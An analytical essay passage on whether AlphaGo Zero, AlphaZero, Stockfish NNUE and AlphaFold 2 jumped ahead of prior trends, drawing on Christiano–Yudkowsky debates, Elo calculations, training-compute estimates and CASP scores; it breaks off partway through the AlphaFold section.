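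The rating for the 3-day version is read from DeepMind's graph in the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*. AlphaZero beat that version 60–40, which corresponds to a lead of only about 70 rating points. It was therefore not a stronger Go player than the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, though it was a more general program.

The 100–0 result is not very informative about the size of the lead. A program rated 610 points above its opponent, which is almost exactly the difference between these two programs' ratings, would win 100 games in a row about one time in twenty. The lead was therefore probably at least that large, but the result puts no upper limit on it. The final rating of 5,185 is more striking because it is over 1,500 points above the best human players, as *truth from zero* (2017) points out. With a gap of 1,500 points, the human would win about one game in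 5,600.

### Christiano's estimate rises to ten years

Later in the September 2021 conversation, Christiano said that his first estimate, which put AlphaGo roughly on trend, understated the jump. AlphaGo was a prototype that was still improving rapidly, and he thought it better to look at the system DeepMind ended up with. He then revised his estimate several times within about two and a half hours.

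He added about 8 stones for DeepMind's best later system to the 4–5 he had credited to the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Programs would have gained about five stones over that period at the old pace, and he judged the system to be 7–10 stones ahead of trend. He attributed about three of those stones to more computing power and suggested a lead of perhaps six years. Allowing for some exaggeration in DeepMind's ratings, he still granted that the system was about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

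After Yudkowsky questioned the use of stones, Christiano redid the calculation in Elo. He took the earlier rate of progress as about 200 points a year, and the new system as about 3,200 points above the system of 2012:

> 3,200 points ÷ 200 points a year = 16 years of progress
>
> 16 years of progress − 5 years that had passed = 11 years ahead

He subtracted at least two years for the hardware the program used during games, and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate differences at the top of the scale, which left 7–9 years. He later added to the same message that his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

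The leading gradualist in this debate accepts that Go programs jumped about a decade ahead of trend, which is a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

Christiano's starting figure was, if anything, too low. A gap of 3,200 points matches the difference between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone, but DeepMind had tested a 2015 version, not a 2012 one. Measured from 2015, AlphaGo Zero made about 16 years of progress in two, which puts it 14 years ahead. Programs had gained a stone or two between 2012 and 2015, so measuring from 2012 adds 230 to 460 points to the gap and gives a lead of 12 to 14 years. Christiano's deductions would reduce this to between 8 and 12 years, so ten is a sensible summary if the deductions are about right.

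### Why self-play ratings exaggerate

Elo treats strength as a single quantity. If A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, the formula predicts that A will score 91% against C. The prediction can fail for programs trained against themselves, because they learn to exploit the particular weaknesses of their own earlier versions. Part of that skill may be useless against other opponents, but it still raises their rating.

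*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) describes a cycle in the results of games between seven versions of AlphaGo and the program Zen. A version with a value network won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network. The policy-network version won every game against Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network version. A single rating for each program cannot represent this cycle, and Elo ratings favoured the wrong program in two of the three pairings.

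The problem is worst when a program's developers rate each version only against the one before. A new version that wins 55% of these games gains 35 points. After a hundred such steps the rating has risen by 3,500, even if some versions won by luck or by a trick that worked only on their predecessor. Leela Zero, an open copy of AlphaGo Zero, reached a rating of about 15,000 in this way. A Go player in the forum thread *How strong is leela zero actually?* guessed that it was really about as strong as AlphaGo Master, which would be below 5,000 on DeepMind's scale. Leela Zero still made real progress, since it also got stronger against fixed sets of opponents, according to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018).

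DeepMind's ratings are much more reliable than Leela Zero's because DeepMind tied its scale to published ratings of other players. But those players were all near the bottom of the scale, and the only programs available as opponents for versions stronger than AlphaGo Lee were other versions of AlphaGo. The best outside check is Master's 60 wins against professionals. A program about 520 points stronger than its opponents would win all 60 games one time in twenty, so Master was probably at least that much stronger than the people it played. Its official rating was about 1,250 points above the best of them.

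Handicap games could provide another check. In *AlphaGo second paper released*, a Go forum discussion, Kirby and pookpooi considered how many handicap stones AlphaGo Zero could give a professional. Pookpooi quoted David Silver's report that AlphaGo Lee beat AlphaGo Fan after giving it three stones, and that Master did the same to AlphaGo Lee. Silver warned against applying these results to people, because AlphaGo trains by self-play and is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself.

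After looking at Master's online games, several Korean professionals thought they would have at least an even chance of beating it with a two-stone handicap. By Christiano's definition of a stone, Master was more than five stones stronger than they were. Self-play inflation may explain part of this difference. Another explanation, suggested by Kirby, is that a fraction of a handicap stone may correspond to a large difference in skill at this level. The professionals may also have been overconfident, since they were judging games they hadn't played.

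Pookpooi estimated, unscientifically by their own account, that AlphaGo Zero would rank about 13.7 dan on the KGS server's scale if the scale went that high. Zen and Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan by 2015. A gain of nearly eight ranks in two years would put AlphaGo Zero a little under six years ahead of the old pace of one rank a year. Christiano deducts two years for hardware, and his range of 7–9 years then allows for at most two years of inflation in the Elo ratings, or 400 points. His estimate of a decade therefore depends on DeepMind's Elo ratings being roughly right at a level where very little outside evidence can confirm them.

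### What was the playing hardware worth?

Christiano's two years for playing hardware amount to 400 points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) allows a test of this, because it measured how much KataGo, a later open program, gained from extra search. KataGo's network was 325 points stronger when it searched 8 continuations per move than with no search, and 1,762 points stronger when it searched 512. Going from 8 to 512 takes six doublings, so each doubling added about 240 points.

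That is more than twice Grace's figure of 100 points per doubling for older programs. The KataGo figure may be inflated, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks. Even so, a machine four times as fast could plausibly account for 400 points, and Christiano's "at least" is appropriate. His earlier allowance of three stones, or 690 points, would remove about three and a half years and still leave a lead of roughly nine to ten years.

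The deduction matters only in comparison with ordinary Go programs. AlphaGo Zero's 2,041-point lead over AlphaGo Fan did not come from playing on a bigger machine. AlphaGo Zero played on 4 TPUs in a single machine, while AlphaGo Lee needed 48 TPUs spread over many machines and AlphaGo Fan needed 176 GPUs. A chart by Silver and Hassabis shows that power consumption fell steeply from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee, and again from AlphaGo Lee to the version after it.

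If hardware gains are removed from the earlier trend too, as with the first AlphaGo, better methods added only about 100 points a year. After Christiano's deduction of 400 points, AlphaGo Zero still leads Crazy Stone by more than 2,800 points, or about 28 years of improvement in methods at the old rate. This figure is very rough and ignores the enormous amount of hardware used for training.

### The cost of training

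Some early commentators confused the hardware AlphaGo Zero used to play with the hardware used to train it. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised DeepMind for training the system in 40 days on four TPUs. Those four chips only ran the finished program during games. Pookpooi reported that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, said training used 2,000 TPUs.

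OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) compares the computation used in well-known training runs since 2012. In the largest runs, it doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero used the most, 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations), so AlphaGo Zero used around 1,700. One of the biggest other runs, a neural translation system, used 79.

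By the same method, training the first AlphaGo's networks took roughly 2.4 to 4.8 petaflop/s-days of computation. They took about 1,450 GPU-days to train, and the estimate holds if each GPU could perform 5 to 10 trillion operations a second and ran at a third of its capacity, as OpenAI assumes for that period. AlphaGo Zero therefore used several hundred times as much computation as the first AlphaGo, only about two years later. Even at the rate the largest AI training runs were growing, computation would have increased about a hundredfold in that time.

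Christiano doesn't deduct anything for this in his Elo calculation. How much he should deduct is unclear, because nobody knows how strong AlphaGo Zero would have been with a hundredth of the training. But spending on Go rose enormously at the same time as the ratings, which supports the small-investment explanation.

OpenAI later estimated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year afterwards with 8 times less computation. This probably overstates the improvement a little if it refers to the level of the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind played AlphaZero only against the 3-day version.

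### Open programs catch up

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. He followed DeepMind's published method, and volunteers ran the training games on their own graphics cards. Facebook built another copy, ELF OpenGo, and trained it on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that ELF OpenGo beat professional players.

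KataGo was far cheaper. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how he trained it from random play on about 27 GPUs for 19 days and surpassed ELF OpenGo:

| Program | Training hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (main Go run) | 5,000 TPUs for several days | about 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for 13–14 days | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 GPUs for 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

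Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, also estimated that KataGo was at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero. Much of the saving came from learning more from each game. AlphaZero's value estimate learns only from who won, while KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the training signal shows that the error was in that corner. KataGo also runs a full search on only about a quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, so it can finish more games on the same hardware while the full searches still supply good targets for learning which moves to choose.

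The computing power needed to train a strong Go program has kept falling. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program to a level comparable to AlphaGo's in five months on 7 GPUs, without human games or any search during training. That is about three GPU-years, which a university group could easily afford.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody can say exactly when an open program passed it. But within about two years, anyone with a good graphics card could run a strongly superhuman Go program. That lead is much shorter than "ten years ahead of trend" suggests, because the ten years refer to how long the old methods would have taken to get there, and rivals could use the better methods DeepMind had published. For the same reason, the quick catch-up is weak evidence that a leading AI laboratory could not stay ahead. A company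 that kept its method secret might have kept its lead for longer.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2017

AlphaGo Zero also revived the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson about whether a single AI could "foom", or rapidly become more capable than the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson had expected progress to depend on knowledge built up in each domain and on many companies supplying one another with specialised parts, and much less on better basic design (which they called "architecture").

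Yudkowsky argued in October 2017 that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the debate. People had spent centuries developing Go openings and tactics, and DeepMind had improved its program by discarding all of them. One laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple system, without needing parts from a broad market. In only two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind stopped bothering. Yudkowsky had expected such speed mainly from an AI that could improve itself, which AlphaGo Zero didn't do in the sense he meant. He concluded that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

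Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple tools could be powerful. Computers have long had simple, general methods that far outdo people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another. The dispute was about whether one small system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He thought that would require complicated combinations of many tools. He accepted that architecture can matter a lot within a single simple tool, but wrote that finding one more such tool could not be much evidence either way about broad systems.

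Yudkowsky's point about human knowledge is a good one, but his explanation of the two-year rise leaves out the several-hundredfold increase in training computation. He mentioned the four TPUs, but attributed the speed of the rise to a better and simpler architecture. He did acknowledge that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. This matters a great deal, because a program can play unlimited practice games of Go and the rules determine who won each one, while a program learning to run a company would have neither advantage.

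Wu's experiments give Hanson some support even within Go. KataGo learned significantly faster when Wu gave it features designed specifically for the game, and he concluded that such features were far from obsolete despite AlphaZero's success without them. But less than two months after Hanson's reply, AlphaZero applied the same method, with nearly the same settings, to chess and shogi, using a separately trained network for each. That makes it more general than a Go program, though still far narrower than the systems Hanson had in mind. He thought the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence, and in 2017 the only such system available to examine was the human brain.

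## Did computer chess, a more heavily worked field, show the same jump?

Neural networks reached chess within a few years of reaching Go, but far more people had already worked on chess. Companies had sold chess programs since the early days of home computers, and public lists had tracked the programs' ratings for decades. If progress in Go jumped because few people had worked on it, similar methods should have made much less difference in chess. In the 2021 conversation, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether neural networks would cause a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs' strength. Yudkowsky guessed that the line would jump for DeepMind's systems but had no strong opinion.

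### The Swedish rating list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated engines from 1984 to 2023 by running thousands of games between them on standard computers at tournament speed. AI Impacts took the top rating at the end of each year up to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the straight-line trend. The one jump that stood out, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress.

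That figure is easy to reproduce. The top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 2,935 in 2007, or about 57 points a year. In 2008 an engine called Deep Rybka 3 raised it to 3,238:

> 303 points ÷ 57 points a year − 1 year that had passed = 4.3 years

Part of this jump came from new hardware. The association moved to much faster computers at the same time, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. Without those points, the jump equals only about two years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then barely rose until 2013, by which time it was back in line with the old trend.

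A straight line on this graph doesn't by itself prove that chess was a crowded field. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in five fields, including chess and Go, and computing power has to grow exponentially to produce steady gains. Chips did improve roughly exponentially, so chess ratings might have risen fairly smoothly even with fewer programmers.

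The list also leaves out AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released for others to test. AI Impacts' finding therefore covers only ordinary engines, and readers have to judge AlphaZero's strength from DeepMind's own matches.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish at that time judged a position by adding up features that people had chosen, such as the pieces on each side, the safety of the kings and the arrangement of the pawns, each multiplied by a tuned weight. It chose moves using alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move once one reply shows that it is worse than an alternative. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 60,000, but AlphaZero's network directed its search to more promising positions.

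In the match that Silver and colleagues reported in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of 100 Elo points.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, thought the conditions made the result fairly meaningless. Doggers printed his objections in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not save time for critical positions, which its programmers had worked hard to teach it. The version used was a year old and ran on more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, with too little memory to store positions it had already analysed. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his own laptop.

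DeepMind answered most of this with a new 1,000-game match in early 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that each program had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the championship. ChessBase, a chess software company and news site, reported that Stockfish also had tables of solved endgames and 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, up from one gigabyte in 2017. AlphaZero used one machine with four TPUs and 44 cores.

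AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839:

> score = (155 + 839 ÷ 2) ÷ 1,000 = 57.45%, a lead of about 52 Elo points

ChessBase gave AlphaZero's lead as 104 Elo points, but that is close to its lead in the 2017 match and doesn't fit this score. Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%.

AlphaZero also won DeepMind's shorter matches against the newest development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book, a library of prepared first moves. With the book, Stockfish won a substantial number of games when it played White, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. Silver and colleagues attribute some of AlphaZero's losses to the randomness they added to its opening moves to avoid repeating games.

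The complaint about a supercomputer applies only to AlphaZero's training. ChessBase pointed out that a graphics card with nearly the same performance as one of AlphaZero's TPUs sold for $1,200. But DeepMind generated the training games on 5,000 TPUs for nine hours, or about five TPU-years. Romstad reasonably called it misleading to say that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after "4 hours of learning".

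At 57 points a year, ordinary progress would take 11 months to cover AlphaZero's 52-point lead. The Stockfish version AlphaZero beat was slightly more than a year old, so by this measure there was no jump. The 100-point lead of 2017 would put AlphaZero less than a year ahead of trend.

### Neural networks in ordinary engines

AlphaZero was one laboratory's project, and DeepMind trained it for chess only briefly. A better test is whether playing strength jumped when developers trying to build the strongest possible engine adopted neural networks.

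Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero on AlphaZero's published method. It lost the final of the engine championship to Stockfish, 49.5–50.5, and then won 53.5–46.5 in 2019 and 52.5–47.5 in 2020. The 2019 score corresponds to a lead of 24 Elo points. Stockfish has won every final since 2020.

Stockfish was still improving without a neural network. Its developers measured version 11, from January 2020, as 150 points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten, a gain of about 50 points a year. The 150-point figure, like other self-play ratings, may be somewhat too high. Still, conventional programming seems to have made up most or all of AlphaZero's lead within about two years.

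In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". It replaced the hand-made formula for judging positions, while the alpha-beta search remained. The network learned from millions of positions that the engine had evaluated with a moderately deep search, so it could estimate in one step what that search would find. It was fast enough for ordinary processors because a typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, and the engine recalculates only the parts that those inputs affect.

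Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network added 93 points in 60,000 very fast games and 89 points in 40,000 somewhat slower games on eight threads. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that a later change, which used the old formula in lopsided positions and the network elsewhere, added about 20 more.

Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, ran his own games and posted the results in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020). He estimated that version 12, the first release with the network, was 112 to 116 points stronger than version 11, but less than 100 points stronger than the best Stockfish without a network. The official test, quoted in *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*, showed a gain of 130 points over version 11.

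| Engine | Compared with | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 match | Stockfish 8 | 100 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 match | Stockfish 8 | 52 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 2019 final | Stockfish of the time | 24 |
| Stockfish 11, no neural network | Stockfish 8 | 150 |
| Stockfish with NNUE, August 2020 | Same engine without it | 89–93 |
| Stockfish 12 | Stockfish 11 | 112–130 |
| Stockfish with NNUE, August 2023 | Old hand-made evaluation | about 250 |

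A gain of 90 points overnight equals one and a half to two years of progress at the old pace. The network then kept improving, partly because the Leela team supplied billions of training positions. By August 2023 the old formula was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation (quoted in *SF wiki exploration*), and the developers removed it. That gap took three years to accumulate, compared with the four or five years it would have taken at the old pace. Gains since then have been modest. Stockfish 19, from September 2026, gained up to 44 points on version 18, which had gained up to 46 on version 17.

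The change is hard to see on the Swedish list. The top rating rose by 44 points in 2020, when Stockfish 12 took the lead, and by only 13 points over the next three years. Yudkowsky's guess about the graph was wrong, at least for a graph of Elo ratings.

### Is low investment the reason?

DeepMind applied the same method to both games. In Go, the result was about ten years ahead of trend by Christiano's estimate, while neither AlphaZero nor NNUE was more than about two years ahead in chess. A ten-year jump also required a smaller gain in chess, about 570 points compared with 2,000 in Go. The small-investment explanation predicts a smaller jump in chess, the more heavily worked field.

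Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind was aiming for a simpler and more general program rather than the strongest possible chess player, and Romstad thought AlphaZero could have been stronger with more work. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on AlphaZero's score, but it doesn't apply to Leela or Stockfish, whose developers spent years trying to gain every point they could.

Frequent draws are a more serious problem because, as Silver and colleagues warn, they compress Elo differences at the top level of chess. Suppose that Stockfish 8 could have drawn half its games against a perfect player. The perfect player would have scored at most 75%, which is a lead of 191 Elo points, or a little over three years of progress. No program could then have shown a ten-year jump in a match against Stockfish 8.

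Comparing thinking time partly avoids this problem. In a July 2021 post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to find how little computing power a new engine needs to beat an old one, and how much the old engine needs to beat the new one. DeepMind had already run a similar test, in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold increase takes six to seven years. Better software would shorten that, but AlphaZero's lead still looks considerably larger by this measure than it does in Elo, where it was 52 points.

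Draws can't explain the modest gain from NNUE as easily. Only 45% of games were drawn in the test that measured a 93-point gain, and Stockfish has since gained hundreds of points in similar tests. NNUE therefore had plenty of room to produce a larger jump than it did.

Another explanation is that the old methods already worked well in chess. *Learning to Play* explains that hand-built methods had succeeded in chess and shogi but not in Go, so in chess a neural network only replaced a formula that was already good. This explanation is hard to separate from investment, because the chess formula was good partly as a result of decades of work. But people had worked on Go full time since about 1990 without finding a comparable formula, so the games themselves probably account for some of the difference.

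Shogi provides limited further evidence. Its best programs used the same kind of search as chess engines and had recently beaten human champions, but draws are rare. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. It still won 46% with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time. So a neural network can gain a lot even where conventional programs are already successful. The lead may be larger than in chess because shogi has few draws, because less work had been done on it, or both. A yearly rating record for shogi programs would show how many years of progress those 400 points represent, and a count of their developers would show whether the field was much less crowded than chess.

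The best way to tell whether low investment or poor old methods explains a jump would be to look at games with only one of the two. If conventional search works well in a game that hardly anyone has programmed, the small-investment explanation predicts a large jump once a serious team arrives, and the rival explanation predicts a small one. The predictions are reversed for a game that many people have worked on without finding a good formula. A convincing test would need a fair number of such games, since chess is a convenient choice for gradualists. One person replying to Christiano's post objected that a long, consistent record is itself a sign of slow progress, so choosing chess for its record means choosing a field without a huge breakthrough.

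Stockfish's volunteers had tested hundreds of small changes on a network that at one point reached 17,466 processor cores, but they had not found NNUE, an improvement worth 90 points that ran on the same machines and came from shogi programmers. Even a crowded field can evidently leave good ideas unused, though this one was worth about two years of progress rather than ten.

Nobody seems to have measured how much work went into computer chess, either. In his post, Christiano also offered $100 to $1,000 for a plausible estimate of total investment in chess engines over time. Without that figure and a similar one for Go, the comparison rests on the safe but vague judgement that chess had received much more work.

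## Was AlphaFold 2 a break in the trend of protein structure prediction?

Protein structure prediction is a harder test of the small-investment explanation than Go. Before DeepMind arrived, individuals and pairs had written most of the leading Go programs, whereas around a hundred research groups were competing in protein structure prediction. Many of these groups had worked on the problem for decades, and a public contest had tracked their progress since 1994.

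A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. Biologists can read the amino acid sequence cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment, for example by scattering X-rays off crystals of the protein, takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, count around 100,000 proteins with known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. Researchers had tried for more than 50 years to close this gap by computing the shape from the sequence.

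### A blind test every two years

The contest is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved but not made public, or are about to solve. They send out only the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to return their predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Because the structures are secret until the end, nobody can tune a method to fit them.

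The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted backbone over the measured one and count how many residues (the amino acids in the chain) fall close to their true positions:

> GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. A prediction with 50% of its residues within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 77.5.

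Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds prediction methods, gives a rough guide to these scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). A random prediction scores about 20, one with the right overall arrangement about 50, and one with an accurate arrangement about 70. Scores rise above 90 only when the small details are also right. CASP's organisers treat anything above 90 as competitive with experiment, because experimental structures also contain errors.

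Targets differ in difficulty. If a laboratory has already solved the structure of a closely related protein, a program can use that structure as a template and adjust it. The hardest targets resemble no known structure, so progress on them is the best measure of whether anyone could compute a protein's shape from its sequence.

### A flat decade, then three steps up

Early successes on hard targets were isolated. In 2004 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington predicted the structure of one small protein to within 1.5 ångströms. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* presents this as the first blind prediction of its kind. But *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) describes average scores on hard targets as basically flat for about ten years before 2012.

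Protein structure prediction began to improve when researchers learned to extract more information from how proteins evolved. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. Pairs of positions that change together across thousands of related proteins are therefore probably in contact. Biologists proposed using this signal in 1994, but for years their statistical methods were too crude to separate it from noise. The table combines the contact-prediction record in Kryshtafovych and colleagues with what they and AlQuraishi report about hard targets.

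| CASP round | Accuracy of the most confident contact predictions | Best results on hard targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | about 20% | roughly flat |
| 2014 | about 20% | small rise |
| 2016 | just under 50% | large rise |
| 2018 (first AlphaFold) | about 70% | GDT_TS above 60 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | no further gain | GDT_TS about 85 |

Academic groups achieved the 2016 rise in accuracy, two years before DeepMind entered CASP. Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit the improvement in contact prediction to better statistical methods. AlQuraishi also thinks a neural network that Jinbo Xu's group published shortly before the 2016 round was important.

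The first AlphaFold extended this work. Earlier programs mostly predicted whether two residues were in contact. AlphaFold predicted the probability of each of a range of distances between them. DeepMind turned these probabilities into a smooth energy function, which is low when the distances are plausible, and adjusted the protein's shape step by step to lower it. Xu had independently begun predicting distances, but his program kept only the most likely one for each pair.

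AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold made about 1.8 rounds' worth of progress in a single round, measured against the average pace from 2012 to 2016. That puts it about a year and a half ahead of trend. He added that the academic advance between 2014 and 2016 had been about as large but had received little press coverage.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

For the 2020 round, CASP14, DeepMind replaced the first AlphaFold with an entirely different system. AlphaFold 2 works in five stages:

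1. It searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table, called an alignment, with one protein in each row and one position of the chain in each column. It also retrieves a few known structures of similar proteins, if there are any.
2. It sets up a second table, the pair representation, with an entry for every pair of residues. Each entry is a list of numbers that comes to encode how the two residues relate, including how far apart they are. A chain of 300 residues has 90,000 entries.
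3. It passes both tables through 48 blocks of a neural network called the Evoformer. In every block, the alignment updates the pair table and the pair table influences how the network reads the alignment.
4. A structure module turns the result into positions in space for all the atoms except hydrogen.
5. The system feeds its output back into the network and runs it again, three more times, to correct the first attempt.

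The Evoformer relies mainly on attention, a technique from language models. Attention updates each entry in a table with a weighted mixture of other entries, and the network computes the weights from the entries themselves. It can therefore give large weights to a few informative relatives of a protein and almost no weight to sequences that the database search included by mistake.

The pair table needs a further constraint, because most tables of distances don't describe any possible object. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. The Evoformer therefore updates pairs in triangles, using what it has computed about A–B and B–C to revise A–C. This makes the triangle inequality easy to learn, though it isn't programmed into the network.

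The structure module treats each residue as a small rigid triangle of backbone atoms. According to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*, all the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and eight successive steps move and rotate them into place. During these steps the module is allowed to break the links of the chain, which never happens in a real protein, so that every region can adjust at once without dragging the rest along. A final clean-up removes small physical impossibilities, such as overlapping atoms, but doesn't make the backbone more accurate.

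DeepMind trained the whole system together to reduce an error that, in simplified form, is

> error = average over all residues k and atoms i of min(d, cap)

Here d is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i after lining up the two structures at residue k. Repeating the comparison at every residue trains the network to predict the structure around each one accurately, and the cap stops a few badly misplaced regions from dominating the loss. The network also estimates its error for each residue, so biologists can see which parts of a prediction to trust.

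AlphaFold 2's training structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. To get more examples, DeepMind used an early version to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained the final version on a mixture of these and real structures.

### Old parts and new ones

Much of AlphaFold 2's design had precedents. Templates are among the oldest tools in the field, and Baker's group, the runner-up in 2020, used them in a similar way. Attention came from work on language, and several groups had already tried it on protein sequences. Computer-vision researchers had already fed a network's output back into it as input. AlQuraishi, and separately John Ingraham and colleagues, had built systems that could be trained end to end, from sequence to structure, though neither was competitive with the best conventional programs. Networks that give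 consistent answers however an object is rotated were an active research area by 2020.

DeepMind's main additions were the continual exchange of information between the alignment and the pair table, the triangle updates, and a form of attention that operates on points in space. Earlier methods usually reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of positions and then discarded it. AlphaFold 2 keeps the sequences and uses them in every block. When Jumper and colleagues removed components one at a time, they found that many mechanisms contributed to the accuracy.

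Like AlphaFold 2, AlphaGo combined known techniques with a few new ones. But rival Go programs had nothing like AlphaGo's value network, whereas other protein prediction groups had working versions of most of AlphaFold 2's components.

### The scores at CASP14

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's best attempts scored above 90 on 58 of 92 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold as a unit) and above 70 on 87 of them. Its typical backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

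The assessors ranked groups by adding up z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group's result on a target exceeds the average of all groups. AlphaFold 2 totalled 244.0, or 2.7 times the runner-up's 90.8. In 2018 the first AlphaFold scored 68.3 on the harder targets, only 1.4 times the runner-up's 48.2, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*. Because the average changes each round, these totals measure how far DeepMind was ahead of its rivals in each round but not how much the field improved between rounds.

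AlphaFold 2's result does not seem to have been a fluke of the CASP contest or to have depended on skilled people correcting the system. DeepMind's staff did intervene on a few proteins, which raised the average score by 1.14 points, but by the end of the round they had improved the automatic system enough to do equally well on its own. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 recently published protein chains with little resemblance to anything in its training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, which is larger than at CASP but still very small, especially for whole chains rather than single domains.

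Some of AlphaFold 2's remaining low scores may not have been due to errors in its predictions. Of the five predictions that scored below 70, AlQuraishi found that three were of proteins whose shape depends partly on neighbouring molecules that AlphaFold 2 was not given. The other two had experimental structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used on flexible proteins. When other researchers reanalysed the laboratory data for one of these, their revised structure agreed with AlphaFold 2's prediction at a GDT_TS of 89.

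### Two years ahead of trend, or thirteen?

After the 2018 round, AlQuraishi extrapolated the trend in average scores for hard targets, including the first AlphaFold's unusually large gain. He wrote that if the trend continued, the average might reach about 85 in two more rounds, in 2022, and people could then call the problem of predicting the chain's overall arrangement solved. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in one round.

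On this trend, the jump is small. Going from about 60 in 2018 to 85 in 2022 requires 6.25 points a year, so

> (85 − 60) ÷ 6.25 points a year − 2 years that had passed = 2 years ahead

But the trend already includes DeepMind's first entry, in 2018. To compare AlphaFold 2 with the field's own pace, we should use the years before that, and the scores for those years have to be reconstructed. The extrapolation implies gains of about 12.5 points a round. If the 2018 gain was that size, and was 1.8 times the earlier average, then academic groups had been gaining about 7 points a round, or 3.5 a year. Including the decade of flat scores lowers the rate much further.

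| Trend used | Points a year | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| AlQuraishi's extrapolation, including the first AlphaFold | 6.25 | 2 years |
| Academic pace, 2012–16, measured from 2018 | 3.5 | 5 years |
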